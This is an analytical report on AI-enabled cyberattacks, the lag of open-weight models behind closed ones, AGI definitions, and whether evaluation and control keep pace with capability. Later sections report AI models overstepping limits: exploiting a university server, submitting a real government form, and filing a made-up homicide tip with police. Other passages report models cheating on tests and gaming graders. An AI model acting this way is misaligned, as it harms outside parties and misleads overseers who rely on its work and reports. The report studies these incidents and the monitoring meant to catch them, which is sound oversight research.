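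Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that AI appeared to have enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reported that some of the department's services were still offline a week after the attack. The government hasn't identified the tools or methods, so nobody outside the investigation can tell how much AI contributed.

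The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The agency said the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and that the AI tools gave them no ability that ordinary criminals lacked. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Such attacks fall well short of original research inside a hardened network, but they can take services down.

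### What three security leaders predicted in March

Kevin Mandia, the former head of Mandiant, stressed prompt patching in 2025 but was much more alarmed a year later. In March 2026 he spoke to CyberScoop with Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, and Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reports that the three expected two to three years of upheaval because AI was finding flaws much faster than organisations could fix them. Mandia predicted "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two".

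Their main prediction has held up well so far. As they described, the count of vulnerabilities has doubled and few repairs have been recorded.

Stamos also predicted, more specifically, that AI might be able to turn flaws into sophisticated working attacks on demand in six months to a year, or between September 2026 and March 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of this ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation that Irregular published the same month, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. The ability therefore arrived at the early end of Stamos's range, though OpenAI restricted who could use it.

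He also said that once Chinese open models reached the level American ones had when he spoke, "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" would have the skill of an elite researcher. By one measure discussed below, the Chinese models reached that level in October. Nothing published since shows large numbers of teenagers working at an elite researcher's standard, and test scores don't reliably predict what a beginner can do with a model.

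It is harder to confirm Mandia's claim that AI agents could get past the detection software on a company's machines in under an hour. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and its predecessor 51 percent, while scores for network attacks and exploiting flaws rose to 100 percent. Mandia founded Armadin, an AI security company that builds such agents, so he has seen more of them than most people but also has a financial interest in customers' concern about them.

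### How long defenders have before open models catch up

OpenAI can monitor the people who use its models and cut them off, but it can't do this with an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Attackers who can't get around a laboratory's safeguards can therefore get a dangerous capability when an open model catches up.

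Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scores as high on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills as the leading closed models did six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. That puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of late March or April, about when Stamos spoke.

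The lag is the most warning a defender can get, and part of it is gone before the defender learns anything. If L is the lag and D is the delay before outsiders find out what the closed model can do, the warning time is

W = L − D

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, so D was about three months. With a lag of six to seven months, a comparable open model would appear in March or early April 2027, three to four months after AISI's results. Haigh used a shorter lag of four to six months, which would put the open model one to three months after the results, though he committed only to "during 2027".

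In three months a company can disconnect systems that don't need the internet, test its backups and rehearse for an attack, but it can't replace the control systems of a power station.

These dates are rough because the lag depends on what testers measure. AISI found open models four to five months behind on 70 short cyber tasks and further behind on its cyber ranges. The evaluation company Vals tested models on two simulated networks, one of which required them to break into one company to reach another. Mediafax reports that a restricted OpenAI model completed about 81 percent of the objectives and the open model DeepSeek 73 percent. An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, against $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the OpenAI model.

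AISI also cautions that its estimate, based on progress up to February 2026, doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the later jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If those jumps depended on methods or computing power that open developers lack, defenders will have more time.

Some attackers don't have to wait for open models. Most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*. Open models are also already good enough for some attacks. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the browser's code but not yet sent to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Users had no warning time for those flaws because the update with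 the fixes didn't exist yet.

Uren (2026) argued in June that advances in open models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. This is an overstatement if a few months of restricted access let defenders repair the most important software first. But Uren is right that restriction only gives defenders more time, and the repair figures suggest that they haven't used all of it.

### Whether these results make AGI irrelevant

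On one reading, dangerous cyber capabilities do arrive before general intelligence. Black Hat MEA argued that attackers don't need AGI and expected the risk to grow as small improvements accumulated. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but probably not the attackers' goals. The November attacks on familiar weaknesses fit this description.

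The strongest evidence for this reading is the models' uneven performance. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy 12 times out of 12. In the same month, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the test tasks, which came from Epoch's own work. A system that can take over a company's network but can't reliably write a research organisation's short articles doesn't match the 99th percentile of skilled adults across most fields, so by DeepMind's definition a dangerous cyber capability has come before AGI.

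The order is less clear under a looser definition of AGI. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September that AGI had arrived, and the model he based this on was also the first that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. If he was right, AGI and dangerous cyber capabilities arrived together, although Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones five months earlier.

The other reading accepts all this, but adds that if attack skills come from general improvement, a planner who watches only cyber tests will keep being surprised. OpenAI didn't build GPT-6 Astra to attack networks. It launched the model with top results in mathematics, science, office work and computer use as well as cybersecurity, including 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath. AISI probably watches cyber tests more closely than anyone, yet CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports AISI's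 admission that progress in 2026 outran its forecasts, even though it revised them upwards throughout the year.

Basing security plans on the weaknesses of current models has worked no better. The Black Hat MEA article treated it as somewhat reassuring that models had been found to lose track of long, multi-stage tasks and struggle to recover from simple errors. Within months, Mythos Preview was completing a 32-step attack.

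A rough calculation suggests that general progress in software would have been a useful guide to Mythos Preview's result on The Last Ones. METR's November figures (a 27-hour time horizon that doubles about every 3.6 months) imply a horizon of around six and a half hours in early April. On the simple curve used earlier to relate success to task length (b = 1), a model with that horizon would complete a 20-hour task about 25 percent of the time. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts, or 30 percent. The two rates are close, but ten attempts are very few, METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, and the calculation uses a doubling time that nobody knew in April.

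This supports paying attention to general progress, but not treating AGI as the event to plan around. A manager who had prepared for 2030 would have been further off on the timing than AISI was. At least one person who considered the narrow capability did see the problem coming, though he gave no date. In October 2025 Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC warned that AI would reveal more flaws than defenders had the capacity to handle, as The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* reported.

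The two readings can therefore be combined. A planner can define the event narrowly, for example as an open-weight model that solves a hardened range, and use general progress to estimate when it will happen. AISI's measurements show how much that estimate can matter. In April it said that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. Over the eight months to December, capabilities would have doubled at the old pace and quadrupled at the new one.

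### Whether the best-defended systems need something close to AGI

Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, from autumn 2025, presents the best case that the worst cyberattacks would require AI close to AGI. John Halstead, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, pointed out that attacking critical infrastructure requires doing very diverse tasks and acting largely independently in unfamiliar environments. The most secure systems defeat even the best human hackers, and an AI that could break into them would be "very close to AGI". Halstead also thought that cyberattacks usually do modest damage. NotPetya, perhaps the most expensive cyberattack in history, cost $10 billion, and other very large attacks have usually cost hundreds of millions.

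In the same article, the security technologist Bruce Schneier asked whether anyone could tell an AI to break into a network and have it do so, and answered that the results "aren't great". This is now out of date, since AISI gave the Astra models almost exactly this instruction and they succeeded every time. His longer-term argument still stands. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws, but a defender who finds one can fix it permanently, and in ten years software tools may catch most flaws before a product goes on sale.

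Later results don't refute Halstead, because nobody has published a test against the kind of system he meant. Zero Energy is much smaller than a national power operator's network and had no security team. Irregular found in September that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI also called its network hardened, but the same model took it over, so the two evaluators evidently set different standards.

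The results do weaken any reassurance people might take from Halstead's claim. Most organisations are far less well defended than those at the top of the scale. An AI that still fails against a nuclear facility could badly harm a hospital, a benefits office or a regional water company, and the NCSC thinks such an AI may already exist. Halstead's argument therefore gives operators of the best-defended systems a reason to watch general AI progress, but it is of little use to anyone else.

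### The tests that would settle the matter

The most useful test would put the same models against people who are trying to stop them. A simple calculation shows how much this could change. Suppose that security staff have a 10 percent chance in each hour of noticing and removing an intruder. The chance of remaining inside for t hours is then

0.9ᵗ

If defenders had a 10 percent chance of detecting an intruder each hour, GPT-6 Astra would have about a 1 percent chance of staying inside long enough to finish at its median time of 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 20 percent chance at its median of 15.4 hours, and 57 percent in its fastest run. Two models with perfect scores on an undefended range could therefore pose very different dangers on a defended one, and each increase in speed would matter more than the scores reflect. The 10 percent figure is invented, and an intruder that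 hides well would lower it, so Irregular's flat results for evasion deserve as much attention as the Zero Energy success.

AISI plans to correct the setup error and to test models from one starting point outside the network and one inside. It also expects to test other laboratories' models. Running each new open-weight model on the same range would measure the lag, which is now only estimated.

Testing small models trained only for cyberattacks could help decide between the two readings. If one that was poor at everything else could solve Zero Energy, general ability would not be necessary, and governments would have to watch many more developers than the few at the frontier. If every such model failed while general-purpose models kept succeeding, progress in general ability would be the better warning sign.

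Investigations of real attacks could provide evidence that tests on cyber ranges cannot. Burnham has ordered an urgent investigation of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. If the findings become public, they could show whether the AI exploited a flaw the department should already have fixed or found one nobody knew about, and how much of the work a person had to do.

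## Whether measurement and safeguards are keeping up with capability

ITPro reported that Jade Leung of AISI told RSAC Conference 2025 that safety and security assessments couldn't keep pace with AI development. Many companies were adopting tests for dangerous abilities, but Leung thought people underestimated how hard such tests are to do well and how much the science is still changing. Some companies had built substantial testing teams, while others hadn't yet hired the staff. Leung thought the work needed "an order of magnitude more effort".

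On the same panel, Rohrer was comfortable with any date for AGI as long as measurement and control advanced together, but Leung said measurement was already behind capability.

Evaluators have done much more since then. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and suggested that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist meant to show whether the results were misleading. In November 2026 three outside groups, AISI, METR and Frontier Design, tested Claude Fable 5.2 before release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Nobody publishes a total for this work, so we can't tell whether it has grown tenfold. The models have also improved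 a great deal in that time.

### Tests that models outgrow

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65 percent with tools, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Fable 5.2. Some of the rise may come from the tools. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had already scored 68 percent on it in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis.

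A test saturates when scores get so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate a better model from a worse one. The random error in a score is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the model's true success rate and n is the number of questions. On a 50-question test, a model that halves its failures from 50 percent to 25 gains 25 points, far more than the error of about seven points. A model that halves them from 4 percent to 2 gains only two points, which is less than the error of nearly three. The second improvement could matter just as much to someone relying on the model, but the test would probably miss it.

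Humanity's Last Exam hasn't saturated yet, but Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often do within two years of release. They also found that test questions have leaked into models' training data. They recommend tests with new questions every month and others that evaluators keep secret, with most of the work done outside the laboratories.

METR has had the same trouble with its time horizons. The tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model could do most of them, METR could not tell how good it was. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reported that the plausible range for one model ran from five hours to 66. That is a gap of 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the latest pace METR has measured. METR has since added harder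 tasks, which allowed it to report horizons of up to 27 hours in November.

Harder tasks are expensive because someone has to measure how long people take to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. At the same hourly rate, 50 tasks that each take a working year would cost over $60 million. The specialists would also need a year to finish, during which the time horizon would grow about tenfold at METR's pace. Evaluators could estimate the human times instead, but the result would then depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

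Models also cheat on tests. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warn that AI agents can use their tools to get around a test. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic measured this by making versions of common tests that no model could pass honestly. According to NIST, the agency that houses the centre, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. A high score may therefore reflect cheating rather than skill at the task, and evaluators have to read through what the model did to find out.

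### Grading real work by hand

Epoch AI's November 2026 trial tested six models on Epoch's own work, with people grading the results by hand. None of the models met Epoch's standard for employees, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings.

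GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent for the quality of its work and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Someone choosing between them from the index alone would have missed this difference.

Part of the explanation may be that developers train models on tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all mainly of programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted.

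In Epoch's trial, models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to keep grading by hand even though it is slow. The trial covers only one research organisation's tasks, so a security team would learn more by repeating it with its own work. For example, a model could investigate last year's alerts, and the analysts who handled them could grade its reports.

### Measuring generality itself

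Evaluators can test AI systems for dangerous abilities without defining AGI, but judging the 2030 forecasts or applying a law that refers to AGI requires a definition. The main schemes for defining AGI would support quite different declarations about whether it has been reached.

| Scheme | Standard of comparison | What an assessor could declare | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Skilled adults | "Competent", "expert" or "exceptional" across a wide range of tasks | Which tasks, and how many |
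| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | A well-educated adult | A score from 0 to 100 percent | How much a serious gap should count |
| Burnell and colleagues, 2026 | A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education | A profile across ten faculties | Where on the profile AGI begins |

Two honest assessors could get identical test results for a system and still place it at different levels on DeepMind's scale, because they could interpret "a wide range" differently. Suppose a system's percentiles among skilled adults in ten fields are 99, 99, 99, 95, 90, 80, 60, 50, 40 and 20. If earning a level requires reaching it in three fields, the system is exceptional. It is expert if the requirement is five fields, competent if it is eight, and below competent if it is all ten.

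The score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues avoids that dispute by fixing the ten areas and weighting them equally. But a system with perfect marks in nine areas and no long-term memory would score 90 percent, although few people would consider an employee who remembered nothing from the day before 90 percent as capable as one who did. GPT-5's score of 57 percent also doesn't mean that developers have done 57 percent of the work, though people may read it that way, because the units of AI measures in general aren't equal, as Lewis points out.

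Burnell and colleagues' profile would clearly show the missing memory. An assessor could report, for instance, that a system beats the median adult in eight of ten faculties and is far behind in the other two. The profile doesn't give a yes-or-no answer, so a committee that needs one would still have to set its own threshold.

Without an agreed measure of AGI, people try the models and decide for themselves. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI after giving it tasks such as making a film, reprogramming a small keyboard and launching a business. Mollick stated a definition and described what he tried, which is more than Brockman or Huang did, but another user with other tasks might reach the opposite verdict.

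### What Anthropic's models did on real websites

Control is harder to measure than capability. A capability test can have a right answer, whereas safe behaviour depends on the situation. *Toward a public science of model behavior* gives the example of a mental health conversation with a vulnerable person, where it's difficult even to write down what the model should do. Much of the evidence about control therefore comes from past failures.

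On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. Most of the cases involved what the company calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. One model used a flaw it had found in a university's server to run commands there so it could finish a calculation. Another submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

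The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model far from Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a made-up tip from a witness who remembered seeing someone near a street named on the page. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The tip went to the site's spam and never reached investigators.

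The delay after the AI model's false homicide tip is more worrying than the tip itself. The model sent it on 18 July, Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it nine days after that, on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident was unacceptable.

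Anthropic can quickly find cases in which its models reached real computer systems during cyber tests, once it looks for them. The evidence was in the company's own records, but nobody had checked them before it began a search in July. Anthropic started reading transcripts on the 23rd and had identified three incidents by the next day. It eventually searched 481 million transcripts and found a fourth, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

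Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why. For most evaluations, the company had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. If reviewers read a fraction f of the transcripts and recognise every incident they see, their chance of finding at least one of k similar incidents is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Anthropic didn't say what fraction it reviewed. If it were 1 percent, reviewers would have a 1 percent chance of catching a one-off event like the false tip, and the model would have to do something similar 69 times before they had a 50 percent chance of catching at least one instance. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch a rare action that does harm the first time, though it can reveal repeated behavior.

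The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also put automatic checks on most evaluations and on most internal work by its frontier models. When it tested these checks on the reported cases, they blocked every one, which is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the people who built the checks knew what those cases looked like. Anthropic is also addressing a cause of the behaviour by correcting training tasks that reward models for getting around restrictions.

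OpenAI also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Companies are looking harder for such behaviour than they used to, so these disclosures can't show whether models are behaving worse. But Anthropic concluded in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. AISI reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

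### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

The strongest evidence of improvement is that two leading laboratories now let outsiders work inside them. In 2025 METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's written answers to its checklist. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person METR team had employee-like access, with company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the company designs its models.

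How much an evaluator can publish depends on which of three tiers it is in. Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require it to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

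OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. More companies may have to make similar agreements. Nvidia, where Rohrer works, is among six companies that signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

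Redactions can still remove the most important part of a report, as they did in METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Outsiders can now learn that a trusted evaluator has seen the evidence, which has some value, but they can't check the evaluator's conclusion.

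Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators keep inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, because banks get whole teams and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he would rather have the six than none. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the announcement the best news he had seen all week.

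Krell's objection is hard to answer at METR's current size. METR had about 30 staff in April, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, so the Anthropic team alone would take a fifth of them. METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts free computing credits. It also lacks the legal authority of bank examiners and relies on an agreement with a company that could decline to renew it.

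### How far the two have moved together

Measurement and control have both improved since 2025, and they are better connected at Anthropic and OpenAI because evaluators can now examine safeguards as well as models. This may meet Rohrer's criterion taken literally, but neither measurement nor control has kept up with capability. Evaluators struggle to find tasks hard enough for the best models, and Anthropic took ten weeks to notice what one of its weaker models had done. Meeting the criterion is therefore no reason to be comfortable with any timeline.

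Anthropic's rule for its own research shows how a safeguard is weakened when its trigger is hard to measure. The company plans to have much stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI doubles the company's pace of progress. In August it said its models hadn't reached that point. METR then estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below two. The estimate also doesn't quite match what the rule measures, because the rule uses an earlier baseline. Cotra thinks the company has probably reached the threshold already, as thezvi reports. Uncertainty about whether it has is enough reason for stronger safeguards, as it was for OpenAI with Astra.

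Lewis's point about units means nobody can draw Rohrer's two curves on one graph. Companies could publish several simpler figures instead. The easiest are the time from an unintended action to its discovery and the time from discovery to telling those affected, which were 72 days and nine days in the Philadelphia case. If these times fell to hours in later cases, control would clearly be catching up, even if the number of cases rose because monitors were finding more of them.

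Another indicator is the rate of unintended actions per million tasks, measured on the same tasks for each new model, including some impossible ones. Many of Anthropic's cases began with an unclear or impossible task, so a model that learned to stop and report the problem should have a lower rate. For measurement, evaluators could report how long each new test remains useful and how long its replacement takes to build. Zero Energy, for example, took five months to build, and models solved it sooner than AISI had predicted. Repeating Epoch's comparison would also help, because a widening gap between benchmark scores and hand-graded work would show that the benchmarks were becoming less useful.

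The most difficult thing to measure is what everyone has missed, but embedded evaluators make a rough estimate possible. Ecologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. In the same way, a company and an outside team could search the same transcripts separately. If the company finds a incidents, the outsiders find b, and c appear on both lists, the total is roughly

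a × b / c

Suppose Anthropic finds 40 incidents and METR's team finds 30. If 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60, and since the teams have found 50 between them, about ten remain. If only ten are on both lists, the estimate rises to 120, and since the teams have found 60, about 60 remain. The method assumes that the searches are independent. Two teams using similar monitors would tend to miss the same incidents, and the true total would then be higher than the estimate. METR's team would therefore have to search with its own tools, before seeing Anthropic's list.
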